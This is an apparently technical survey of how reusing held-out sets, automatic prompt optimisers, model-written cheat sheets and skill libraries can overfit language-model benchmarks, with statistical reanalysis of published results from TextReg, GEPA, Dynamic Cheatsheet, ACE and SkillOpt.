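If the margin is 2 points and four entries score 70.0%, 71.3%, 72.4% and 73.5%, the contestant sees 70%, 70%, 72% and 72%. Small differences, which are mostly luck, stay hidden. The published score can improve at most about 50 times, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers.

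Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score grows no faster than the cube root of ln(kn)/n. Organisers who don't want to choose a margin can use one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best, calculated from their scores on each problem.

The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard when tested on 1,785 submissions to a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder does no harm. The Ladder works less well when contestants have several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden problems needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

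Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a similar safeguard for a single analyst. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the author and the held-out set:

1. The author submits a version, and the program scores it on both the tuning set and the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, the author gets the tuning score back. The author learns only that the two scores are close.
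3. If they differ by more, the author gets the held-out score with some noise added, and the program deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a version scores 78% on the tuning set and 77% on the held-out set, the procedure will probably return 78%. If a version scores 85% and 76%, the procedure will return something close to 76% and use up part of the budget. The noise limits each held-out problem's influence on the answers, so the author can't gradually work out what the problems are. Dwork and colleagues prove that the author can check an enormous number of versions this way, as long as few of them overfit.

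Neither guarantee is much use at the scale of a typical cheat-sheet project. With 45 versions and 400 problems, the cube root in the Ladder's error bound is about 29 points, before any constant factor. For Thresholdout with 45 versions and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem require about 1.3 million held-out problems to keep the error within 10 points at 95% confidence. Testing each version on its own fresh set of 375 problems would give the same assurance with about 17,000 problems in total.

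The constants are surely pessimistic, but the habits behind the algorithms are still sensible. An author should consult the held-out set rarely, ignore small differences and stop after a few bad surprises.

### Why reuse often did less damage than feared

In the image study by Recht and colleagues, the classifiers that scored highest on the old test images tended to lose the least on new ones, even though the old images had been reused for years. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 more points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 more on the new CIFAR-10 images.

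*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who use a test set only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are in effect following the Ladder's rules. It probably also helps that the image benchmarks have thousands of test images and that good classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

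This is only mildly reassuring for cheat sheets. People who write them often work with a few dozen or a few hundred problems, where the selection effect is several times larger. They can also read the problems and write the answers into the sheet.

### Two cases from the history of prompting

Around 2020, researchers reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that earlier work had often used many more examples to choose the prompt. Prompts chosen using only the handful did barely better than random picks, and much worse than prompts chosen with a large validation set. The published accuracies may well have been right for the prompts used, but the earlier work had understated how many examples were needed to achieve them.

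Later results partly support this. When Hu and Tang increased the selection set from 16 to 256 problems, a small model's real gain on question sorting rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school arithmetic, the larger set made no clear difference. A report on a tuned aid should therefore count the problems used to choose it, even if none of them appears in the aid's text.

Medprompt is a good example of how to use a held-out set. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft developed this combination of prompting methods to help GPT-4 answer medical exam questions (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Before they began, they set aside a random part of each benchmark as "eyes-off" data and did not look at it until the method was final. GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions used in development and 91.3% on the held-out ones, so months of tuning had produced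 no visible adaptivity gap.

The eyes-off questions came from the same benchmarks as the others, so they could not reveal a distribution gap. They also could not show whether the method would suit later models. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), members of the same group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview without Medprompt outperformed GPT-4 with it. Worked examples, one of Medprompt's main ingredients, made o1-preview perform worse.

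## Automatic prompt optimisers: narrow rules and memorised answers

Automatic prompt optimisers are prone to the selection effect. They can also put details of particular tuning problems into the prompt, because they write each version after reading those problems, often with the correct answers.

### How a reflective optimiser works

A reflective optimiser uses one language model to do the task and another, usually stronger, to criticise and rewrite the prompt. A typical round has five steps:

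1. The task model answers a small batch of tuning problems, often only three, with the current prompt.
2. The program scores the answers and collects the failures, along with the model's reasoning and the correct answers.
3. The stronger model reads this material and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong.
4. It rewrites the prompt to fix the fault.
5. The program tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better.

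*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) compares the diagnosis to a gradient, the quantity an ordinary training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights in the right direction. In one example, a counting task, the starting prompt included instructions to reason step by step and answer in a fixed format. The optimised prompt added instructions that would suit almost any counting problem: list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

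*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful way to choose which versions of a prompt to keep. If a rewrite beats its parent on a small batch of problems, the program tests it on a separate validation set that the rewriting model does not see. The program keeps a pool of versions and usually bases the next rewrite on one that scores best on at least some validation problems. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest average validation score. Across six tasks, the resulting prompts beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average.

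### How narrow rules get in

Fu and colleagues contrast two counting rules for a model: list every item before giving a total, and count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits.

Suppose the task model solves two of the three problems in a batch and fails the third because it counted tomatoes as fruit. Adding a rule against counting tomatoes as fruit raises the batch score from 67% to 100%, so the rewrite passes. If tomatoes appear in one problem in 200, a validation set of 100 problems will probably contain none. The rule then doesn't directly affect the validation score, and nothing in the loop removes it.

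A rewrite also tends to change several things at once, so it can add a narrow rule along with a useful one. One of GEPA's published prompts, for writing search queries, includes the sensible advice to look for the wider region when a document covers only a small parish. Its example is a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which appears to come from a tuning question.

*AgentGrad* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts for teams of agents, gives a rare count of how often answers leak. A judge model found correct answers in 112 of 973 diagnoses of single problems, but in none of the 312 more general diagnoses condensed from them. Even so, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material from specific problems, possibly because the optimiser also received worked examples.

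### A measure of wasted text

Fu and colleagues propose a measure of how much of a prompt goes on narrow rules. The scope of a rule is its average relevance to the inputs on which the prompt should work, from 0 to 1. Then

inefficiency = prompt length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

If a 30-token prompt contains only the two counting rules, with a scope of 1 for the listing rule and 0.01 for the tomato rule, its average scope is about 0.5 and its inefficiency is about 15.

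The measure is informative, but it can improve even when a prompt gets longer and keeps its narrow rules. Adding ten tokens that tell the model to check its total, a rule with a scope of 1, raises the average scope to 0.67 and lowers the inefficiency to about 13, although the tomato rule is still there. Scope also doesn't measure whether a rule is right. "Answer 'false' when in doubt" applies to every problem in the algebra contest, so it has a high scope, but it can do harm.

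Fu and colleagues' optimiser, also called TextReg, never calculates this number. It counts tokens exactly but uses a language model to judge whether the rules have become narrower. A more direct check would be to delete one rule at a time and count how many answers change on a varied set of problems.

TextReg adds three stages to the usual loop:

1. **Filter the diagnosis.** A model sorts each piece of feedback into broad rules, patches for a single case and matters of style, and keeps only the broad rules. It consults a record of earlier accepted rules, on the theory that a lesson which keeps coming up is probably general.
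2. **Inspect the last rewrite.** If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, a model writes instructions for shortening it. If a model judges that the rules have become narrower, it writes instructions for broadening or deleting them.
3. **Rewrite with both kinds of advice.** The rewriting model receives the task feedback and the instructions about length and breadth together. If it cannot satisfy both, the task feedback wins.

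The first stage should discard the feedback on the tomato problem before it reaches the prompt. If a tomato rule gets in anyway, the optimiser can still remove it in the second stage.

### TextReg on harder problems and other models

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three tasks: working out the order of three objects from clues, following three objects through a series of swaps, and solving school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Their shifted splits used five or seven objects for the first two tasks, and problems from two other benchmarks, SVAMP and MultiArith, for arithmetic. They compared TextReg with TextGrad and with REVOLVE, an optimiser that also tracks how replies change between rounds. Each optimiser produced four prompts per task, each from a separate run.

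The table averages the published accuracies over four small test models. The untuned prompt is a fixed request for step-by-step reasoning.

| Shifted split | Untuned | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
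| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

TextReg scores higher than both competing methods on every row. Compared with no tuning, it helps a great deal on swaps, slightly on ordering and not noticeably on arithmetic. TextGrad lowers scores on four of the six rows, but these are averages, and results differ widely between models. Its losses on arithmetic come almost entirely from Phi-3.5 Mini.

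TextReg's headline gains of up to 11.8 points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE also come from Phi-3.5 Mini, on ordering problems. With five objects, TextReg scored 57.9% and TextGrad 46.1%, but the untuned prompt scored 57.0%. With seven, TextReg scored 55.2%, REVOLVE 38.7% and the untuned prompt 50.5%. These gains therefore mostly reflect how much the rival prompts lowered accuracy. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on seven-object swaps are better evidence for TextReg. Accuracy there was 48.5% without tuning, 66.7% with TextGrad and 76.6% with TextReg, so even TextGrad's prompts carried an 18-point gain over to harder problems.

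The model changed along with the problems, because every optimiser tuned its prompts on Qwen2.5 7B, which was not among the four test models. Fu and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which they tuned and tested prompts on the same model. On seven-object swaps with Llama 3 8B, TextGrad's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 47.6%, and TextReg's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. With Phi-3.5 Mini, TextReg went from slightly behind TextGrad to 1.7 points ahead. For Llama at least, most of what looked like overfitting to three-object problems was a poor fit between the prompt and a model it wasn't tuned on.

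Extra computation also explains part of TextReg's lead over TextGrad. TextReg makes 174 calls to the stronger model per run, while TextGrad makes 84. Fu and colleagues therefore let TextGrad generate eight rewrites per round and choose the one that best carried out the task feedback, which raised its total to 180 calls. On the four splits with more objects, this cut TextReg's average lead by about two thirds, from 7.0 points to 2.3.

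Shortening prompts is not enough by itself. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's but did worse, and adding a length penalty to TextGrad closed only about a third of its gap to TextReg. On a larger test model, Qwen2.5 32B, all the optimisers did well and TextReg led TextGrad by only 1 to 2 points, perhaps because stronger models follow less of the bad advice in a prompt.

In the ablations, removing any of the three stages lowered average accuracy on the harder ordering and swap problems for all four models. On new three-object problems, removing the second stage raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.1%, so the checks on length and breadth slightly reduce accuracy on familiar problems but improve it on harder ones. Removing the first stage lowered accuracy on the three-object problems from 88.8% to 85.8%, so discarding narrow feedback seems to have helped on both kinds of problem.

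An author who tested only on new problems from the tuning source could easily have picked the wrong optimiser, because TextGrad scored 89.8% on three-object swaps and TextReg scored 86.0%.

### An earlier remedy

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, had already tried to make optimised prompts generalise better. In the usual loop, tuning-set accuracy on GSM8K was, at its best point, about 10 points higher than validation accuracy. To reduce overfitting, they borrowed seven techniques from neural-network training, such as limiting how many sentences may change per round. The technique most similar to TextReg is an instruction to simplify sentences and delete irrelevant ones.

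Adding that instruction raised average accuracy on all four test sets. The largest gain was on object counting, where prompts from GSM8K improved from 81.0% to 87.2% over six runs. That gain is only suggestive, because counting scores in similar experiments had standard deviations of 9 to 14 points between runs. Using 100 tuning problems instead of 50 raised the counting score from 85.0% to 90.3% and made it far more consistent. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, DLPO was within half a point of TextReg on five-object swaps and trailed it by 2 to 4 points on the other three splits.

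### An answer key in a research agent's prompt

Narrow rules still contain some advice. An optimiser can also copy tuning questions and their answers straight into the prompt, as Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found when they used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for planning and writing and one for research. Its reward on each task runs from 0 to 1:

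reward = answer correct (0 or 1) × (0.25 × working links + 0.30 × relevant sources + 0.30 × sources that support the claims + 0.15 × proper numbering)

Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for tuning, 24 for validation and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared in more than one set. GEPA tried six rewrites on the full validation set and returned the fourth. Validation reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874. Held-out reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The rewrite was worth using, but the validation gain was 2.6 times the held-out gain.

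The winning prompts contain good general advice: state the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. They also contain long sections that give the exact answers and sources for tuning questions, such as how many languages a certain model supports. These sections make up 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the research prompt.

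The answer key was in the prompt from the first accepted rewrite. Validation did not filter it out because the answers came with useful advice, and validation could only accept or reject the whole rewrite. *P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA to help train a model, argues that a separate selection set filters out memorised answers because they bring no benefit on unseen problems. That argument works for a rewrite that adds only answers.

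### Did the answer key earn anything?

Lumer and colleagues ran the starting and winning prompts on the 24 tuning tasks. The winning prompt raised reward by 0.090, close to the held-out gain of 0.079, and the agent got 22 of the 24 answers right with either prompt. They conclude that the answer key did not help, even on the questions it covered.

The number of correct answers stayed flat, which is good evidence that the key did little, but the rest of the test is weak. Across the 24 held-out tasks, the change in reward per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the standard error of the average gain was about 0.065. The test could easily miss a benefit of 0.1 from the key.

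The key probably didn't cover all 24 tasks either. GEPA showed the rewriting model three tasks at a time, and the winning prompt came from three successive rewrites of the starting prompt. If the answers came only from those batches, the key covers at most nine tasks. Lumer and colleagues found verbatim answers for half of the tuning topics. The twelve tasks on those topics gained 0.089 and the other twelve gained 0.090, which again suggests no benefit from the answers, though with an even larger margin of error.

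The cleanest test would run the winning prompt with and without its answer key on the tasks the key covers. Lumer and colleagues removed the key and two citation examples that contained answers, but they tested the trimmed prompt only on 100 held-out tasks. Reward was 0.684 with the starting prompt, 0.731 with the trimmed one and 0.767 with the full one. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. So the general advice accounted for at least a good part of the gain, and a user would lose little by deleting the answers.

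### Was the gap due to selection?

If the key added nothing to the score, something else must explain why the validation gain exceeded the held-out gain by 0.123. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a few tasks and to noisy scoring, part of which is done by language models.

They are right to reject memorisation as an explanation for the validation score. The validation tasks share no topics with the tuning tasks, so the answer key could not have supplied their answers. The test on the 24 tuning tasks separately shows whether memorised answers raise scores at all.

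Selection may explain about half of the gap. The standard error for a gain on 24 tasks is 0.065, so the best of six equally good rewrites would gain about 0.06 through selection. The other 0.06 is about one standard error, so it could be chance. Two more runs of the optimiser gave gaps of 0.160 and 0.034. The average over the three runs, 0.106, is more than selection would produce, perhaps because these 24 tasks happened to have more room for improvement.

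The noisy judge is a less convincing culprit. Lumer and colleagues later scored the winning version on the validation tasks again and published each component of the reward. Every answer was correct this time, so the components can be combined exactly:

0.25 × 0.937 + 0.30 × 0.908 + 0.30 × 0.645 + 0.15 × 1.000 ≈ 0.850

If a lucky round of judging had produced the original 0.874, the new score should have dropped much closer to the held-out 0.781, but it fell by only 0.024. In another experiment, averaging three rounds of judging during optimisation gave a gap of 0.049 instead of 0.043. That comparison had only two runs per setting, but it gives no sign that judging noise was the problem.

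Most of the luck seems to have come from which tasks were in the validation set. In the later scoring, the agent answered 21 of the 24 validation questions correctly with the starting prompt and all 24 with the winning one. Those three extra correct answers add roughly 0.1 to the average reward, about half of the validation gain. On 200 held-out tasks, the winning prompt corrected 12 of the 21 wrong answers and made 6 of the 179 right ones wrong. At those rates, the chance of correcting all three validation errors without introducing any new ones is about 9%, which is not very surprising for the best of several versions.

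Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, simulated how much of a score gain selection alone would produce in their own experiments. On competition mathematics with DeepSeek V4 Flash, two optimisers each raised their selection scores by 6.0 points. SkillOpt, which edits a skill document, tried 20 versions on 50 problems, and the best of these would typically gain 6.2 points by chance alone. Its held-out gain was 0.4 points. GEPA tried three versions on 100 problems, where chance alone would produce a gain above 4.9 points only one time in twenty. Its held-out gain was 5.6 points.

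Selection doesn't explain every reversal, though. With Qwen3.8 27B on questions that draw on several documents, SkillOpt's selection score rose by 15.6 points while its held-out score fell by 3.2. In the same optimiser's run with DeepSeek, chance would rarely have produced a gain that large.

### One overall score as feedback

Lumer and colleagues also varied what the rewriting model learned from each test. Normally, the feedback named each part of the reward and gave the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. In one variant, the model received only the overall score. They ran each setting twice and tested the prompts on 120 held-out tasks:

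| Feedback during tuning | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores and reasons | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| The same, with coarser scores | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| The same, with three rounds of judging | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One overall score | +0.040 | −0.021 |

A model told only that a report scored 0.6 has to guess what to change. If it is also told that a cited page failed to support a claim, it can write a rule about checking cited pages.

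The evidence that the gain was lost is stronger than the evidence of actual harm. One of the two runs with an overall score found no improvement and kept the starting prompt. The reported average and spread are consistent with a change of zero for that run and −0.042 for the other. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 0.03, so the other run's prompt may have been harmless.

Detailed feedback that lets a model work out a general rule can also contain the answers. Withholding correct answers from the model that rewrites the prompt would block the most direct leak, but it might make some failures harder to diagnose.

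### Counting answers gained and lost

An average score can hide what a rewrite did to individual problems. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compare the starting and final prompts problem by problem. If the new prompt turns R wrong answers into right ones and G right answers into wrong ones, then

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Their optimiser uses GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for smaller models. These are four of their results on test problems:

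| Task | Model | Gained | Lost | Net | Churn | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 | 42 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 38 |
| Recognising hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 | 49 |
| Recognising hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 | 49 |

On hearsay, a yes-or-no question about legal evidence, both models' accuracy changed by only 2 points, but the new prompts altered between a quarter and a third of the answers, enough for someone who relied on the old answers to notice. Random variation between runs probably explains few of these changes, because repeating an unchanged prompt on the instruction-following task changed only one answer in 42.

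Churn also gives a quick test for luck. If two prompts are equally good, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the net change will typically be no larger than the square root of the churn. For GPT-4.1 Mini on hearsay, the square root is 3.6, so a net gain of one is no evidence of improvement. On precise instructions it is 3.7, so a net gain of ten is probably real.

The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini is an example of overfitting without copied answers. It sets out a six-step legal procedure and raised accuracy on 25 validation problems from 76% to 96%. The optimiser could see those problems from the second round on, so they were in effect part of the tuning set. Across all 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation problems and 5.2 points on test problems.

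Mitra and Mahmud showed the optimiser which answers its previous rewrite had gained and lost. In a small experiment on hearsay, this reduced the number of tuning problems that switched between right and wrong from 5.2 per round to 3.1. Test accuracy fell by about 5 points with or without this feedback, so steadier rewriting did not generalise better.

### Why leaked answers paid on hearsay

In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave an earlier version of their optimiser the test problems. With 64 hearsay questions held out, optimisation raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 (73.4%). When the optimiser received the same questions and their answers as feedback, the number rose to 61 (95.3%). This was one run, but a difference of 14 answers is too large to dismiss.

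Leaked answers helped a lot here, although an answer key did little for the research agent. The most obvious difference is that there was more room for improvement here. Twenty hearsay answers, nearly a third of the test, were wrong at the start. The agent got only two of its 24 tuning answers wrong, and correcting both would have raised its average reward by at most about 0.07.

The scoring also differs. On hearsay, a correct "yes" or "no" earns full marks. The agent must also find pages that support its claims, and remembering an answer does not give it those pages. The key did list some sources, but most of the agent's lost reward came from citations that did not support specific claims.

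The hearsay optimiser probably saw far more of the questions it was scored on than the agent did. In the version Mitra and Mahmud describe in full, the rewriting model receives every tuning problem in every round, not three at a time. If the earlier version worked the same way, it could adapt the prompt to all 64 questions. The agent's key probably covered nine tasks at most, and some of its entries were wrong.

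The 95.3% may not be pure memorisation, since 64 extra questions with answers could also have helped GPT-5 write better general rules about hearsay. But the later instructions to the optimiser suggest that copying was a concern. They forbid it to reuse the story of any problem it has seen, even with the names changed, because the smaller model matches new cases to familiar stories. A search for shared wording would miss such a copy. Scoring the 95.3% prompt on fresh hearsay questions would show how much of the gain came from better rules, but Mitra and Mahmud report no such test.

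## Model-written cheat sheets and libraries that grow during use

Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave their optimiser the test problems. Some other systems are exposed to test problems in normal use, because the model keeps notes while it works through a benchmark. The simplest model-written aid avoids this exposure because the model writes one sheet from a fixed set of examples and doesn't update it afterwards.

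### One sheet from many examples

Honda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write a cheat sheet for each of eight tasks, which included sorting words alphabetically and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They used 150 solved examples for most tasks, and 100 for one with fewer problems, and asked the model to cover only the difficult points. They then tested each sheet on about 100 other problems from the same task.

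The sheet came within a point of the full set's accuracy. The prompt with the sheet averaged 2,036 tokens, against 2,334 for eight examples and 42,461 for the full set. Looking up eight similar examples for each problem gave 86.9% to 89.1% accuracy, depending on the search method, against 90.0% for the sheet.

The sheet's gain would probably be a little smaller on tasks picked at random. Honda and colleagues ran each candidate task once and kept the eight tasks on which the full set of examples beat eight examples by more than a point. With 100 test problems, luck alone can easily produce a lead of one point. The selection still makes sense for their question, which was whether a sheet can preserve the benefit of many examples.

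They also edited the sheet for a task about whom a pronoun refers to, after studying its errors. The sheet contained advice to use common sense in cases where the right answer was "ambiguous". Deleting that advice and forbidding common sense raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. They probably measured this on the same problems whose errors they had studied, in which case those problems had become a tuning set.

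Two side experiments used a mild shift between the questions behind the sheet and the test questions. One made the sheet from competition mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. The other made the sheet from questions in the wider GPQA collection and tested it on other questions, the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the sheet and eight examples each scored 94.5% on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, the sheet scored 60.4% and the examples 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error for 198 questions. The shift did no visible harm, but the sheet had no clear advantage to lose. None of the tests used harder versions of the eight main tasks or a different mix of answers.

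Honda and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1's sheets to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gains were similar on most tasks, but on the others the sheets did worse than eight examples. They set those cases aside because many examples didn't help Gemini there either, but anyone using the sheets for those tasks would still have done better with eight examples.

### Notes that change during the test

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, let a model keep rewriting its own sheet. In the basic version, the model goes through the same cycle for each problem:

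1. It reads the problem and its current notes, and answers.
2. It judges for itself whether the answer looks right, since nobody supplies the correct one.
3. It rewrites the notes, adding anything that seems reusable and removing what seems wrong.

A second version searches for the three most similar earlier problems, updates the notes with their help, and only then answers.

The best-known result comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, for example 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) = 24. GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99 with the second version. Early in the second run, the model wrote a short Python program that tries every combination and stored it in its notes. After that it only had to run the program on each new puzzle.

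A rough calculation shows how much such a score owes to the benchmark. Suppose the model solves a share p of the puzzles until it stores the program after puzzle k, and solves all the rest. On a benchmark of n puzzles,

score = 1 − (k/n) × (1 − p)

GPT-4o solved 19% with the same instructions but empty notes, and 93% with the basic version, which fits the model discovering the program after about nine puzzles. If it made the discovery at the same point, it would score 64% on a set of 20 puzzles and more than 99% on a set of 1,000. Mixing the 100 puzzles with 900 science questions that the program can't help with would cut the gain in overall score from 74 points to about 7. The notes would be equally good in every case, so the score depends on the benchmark's length and how alike its problems are, as well as on what the model learned.

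The program works on any Game of 24, so it isn't overfitted to the 100 puzzles. It might also help with a puzzle that asks for 25, depending on how GPT-4o wrote it, but Suzgun and colleagues didn't test that.

A uniform benchmark is not enough by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and went only from 12% to 14%.

### Separating the notes from the instructions

The headline gains compare the full system with a plain prompt. But the full system also has better instructions, including advice on writing and running code. The version with empty notes has these too, so it is the right baseline for the notes themselves. These are the results for the version that searches earlier problems:

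| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompt | Empty notes | Growing notes | Effect of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% | +80.0 |
| Filling in operators | Claude | 44.8% | 56.4% | 97.8% | +41.4 |
| Filling in operators | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% | +11.2 |
| AIME 2020–24 | Claude | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% | +10.5 |
| AIME 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% | +0.7 |
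| GPQA-Diamond | Claude | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% | +8.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 0.0 |

On AIME, a mathematics competition for American schools, Claude's score rose by 34 points, 23 of which came from the instructions. The notes helped most on the two benchmarks where one program solves every problem. On the more varied benchmarks, Claude gained about 10 points from the notes and GPT-4o gained almost nothing.

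### When test items are also tuning items

In the basic version, the model answers each problem before that problem can affect the notes, so the average score fairly measures how the system does on this stream of problems in this order. It isn't a held-out score for the finished notes, because every test problem has helped shape them. A held-out score requires freezing the notes and testing them on new problems.

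The order of the problems matters too. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that putting related problems early could speed up learning. If so, two researchers could run the same system on the same problems in different orders and get different scores.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that keeps its notes as a list of separate items and adds or edits a few at a time. In some runs on the test split, ACE receives the correct answer to each question after the model has answered it. One benchmark, FiNER, asks the model to label items in financial documents with one of 139 types, so a type from an early question can easily come up again later. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% on FiNER without notes. With ACE, it scored 76.7% when the system received the correct answers and 67.3% when it didn't, so the gain depended on the answers to earlier test questions.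 The 76.7% is a legitimate result for users who will also supply correct answers as they go, but is of little use to those who won't.

ACE also has a cleaner mode, in which the model learns from a training split and the notes then stay fixed. On FiNER this did slightly better, at 78.3% with correct answers for the training questions. AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate apps such as email, allows a cross-split comparison, because it has a normal test split and a harder "challenge" split. In these runs the model never saw correct answers, only whether its code worked:

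| Notes | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 41.5% |
| Learned on training tasks, then fixed | 75.0% | 54.4% |
| Learned on training tasks, then updated during the test | 69.6% | 66.0% |

The fixed notes raised the score by 11 points on the normal split and 13 on the challenge split, so they showed no sign of suiting only the easier tasks. This is some of the best evidence that a model-written aid can still help when the task distribution shifts. Updating the notes during the test added nearly 12 points on the challenge split, where there was presumably more left to learn. The normal score was 5 points lower than with fixed notes, but that drop may be noise between runs.

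Notes can also get worse because the model drops content when it rewrites them. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite all its notes after every AppWorld task, the notes grew to 18,282 tokens, with accuracy at 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the score without notes. Lost content caused this drop, though it could be mistaken for overfitting. ACE's small edits are meant to prevent such losses.

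### Skill documents on unseen tasks

A shared library has to help with tasks its author never saw. In SkillsBench, human-written skill documents raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points. Contributors wrote the documents independently of the benchmark, so the gain is evidence of transfer. But Li and colleagues matched each task with suitable documents and rejected tasks on which the documents made no measurable difference, so a typical document would probably help less on a typical task.

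Scores on 13 of the 87 tasks were lower with documents. Li and colleagues attribute this to documents that prescribe an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replace a better approach the agent would have used, or recommend a tool the agent can't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses are tiny. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, equals four runs.

The size of the library seems to matter more. Tasks with up to three documents gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10. Very long, exhaustive documents added only 0.7 points. These figures compare different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the contrast.

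Li and colleagues found several reasons why the documents that agents wrote for themselves left three pairings below their baselines. Sometimes the agent never opened its document, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the content was confidently wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that the average loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. None of these results test a library in the usual sense. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote each document after seeing the task and used it at once, and that existing benchmarks didn't cover libraries completed before the tasks are revealed.

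Han and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public skill documents for software engineering by running tasks from real code repositories with and without them, using four combinations of agent and model. Only a few documents helped, by up to 17.7 points. The ranking of individual documents is uncertain because the 3,920 pairs of runs include only about ten per document for each combination. But the overall results are much less favourable than in SkillsBench, probably because nobody had screened these documents for usefulness.

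### Why two tests of SkillOpt disagree

SkillOpt, the optimiser that edits a skill document, has produced both very good and very poor results on held-out tasks. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided each of six benchmarks into three parts. The optimiser learned from the first part and accepted an edit only if it raised the score on the second. The reported results come from the third. Across seven models, the finished documents raised scores by 17.6 points on average, and none of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark got worse.

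Untested documents were riskier. In the same comparison, documents that a model wrote in one go lowered the score in 8 of the 42 combinations, and human-written ones did so in 11. One human-written guide to simulated household tasks raised GPT-5.5's score by 8 points but lowered the scores of all six other models, by up to 16 points.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, ran SkillOpt, GEPA and a third optimiser on long tasks: repairing a computer system through a terminal, serving customers and running business workflows. The optimisers produced sixteen new documents for two models. On unseen tasks from the same benchmarks, the models scored on average 0.1 points higher with these documents than with the one the optimisers had started from.

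The average combines gains and losses. On the tasks used to choose between versions, agents using the SkillOpt and GEPA documents newly solved 12.5% and newly failed 2.7%. On unseen tasks the figures were 8.9% and 6.9%, close to the differences between two runs with the unchanged starting document. Most of the apparent improvement came from choosing versions that happened to do well on the selection tasks. Agents also read about 16% more text per task with the new documents, because many of the added rules were instructions to recheck their work or act one step at a time.

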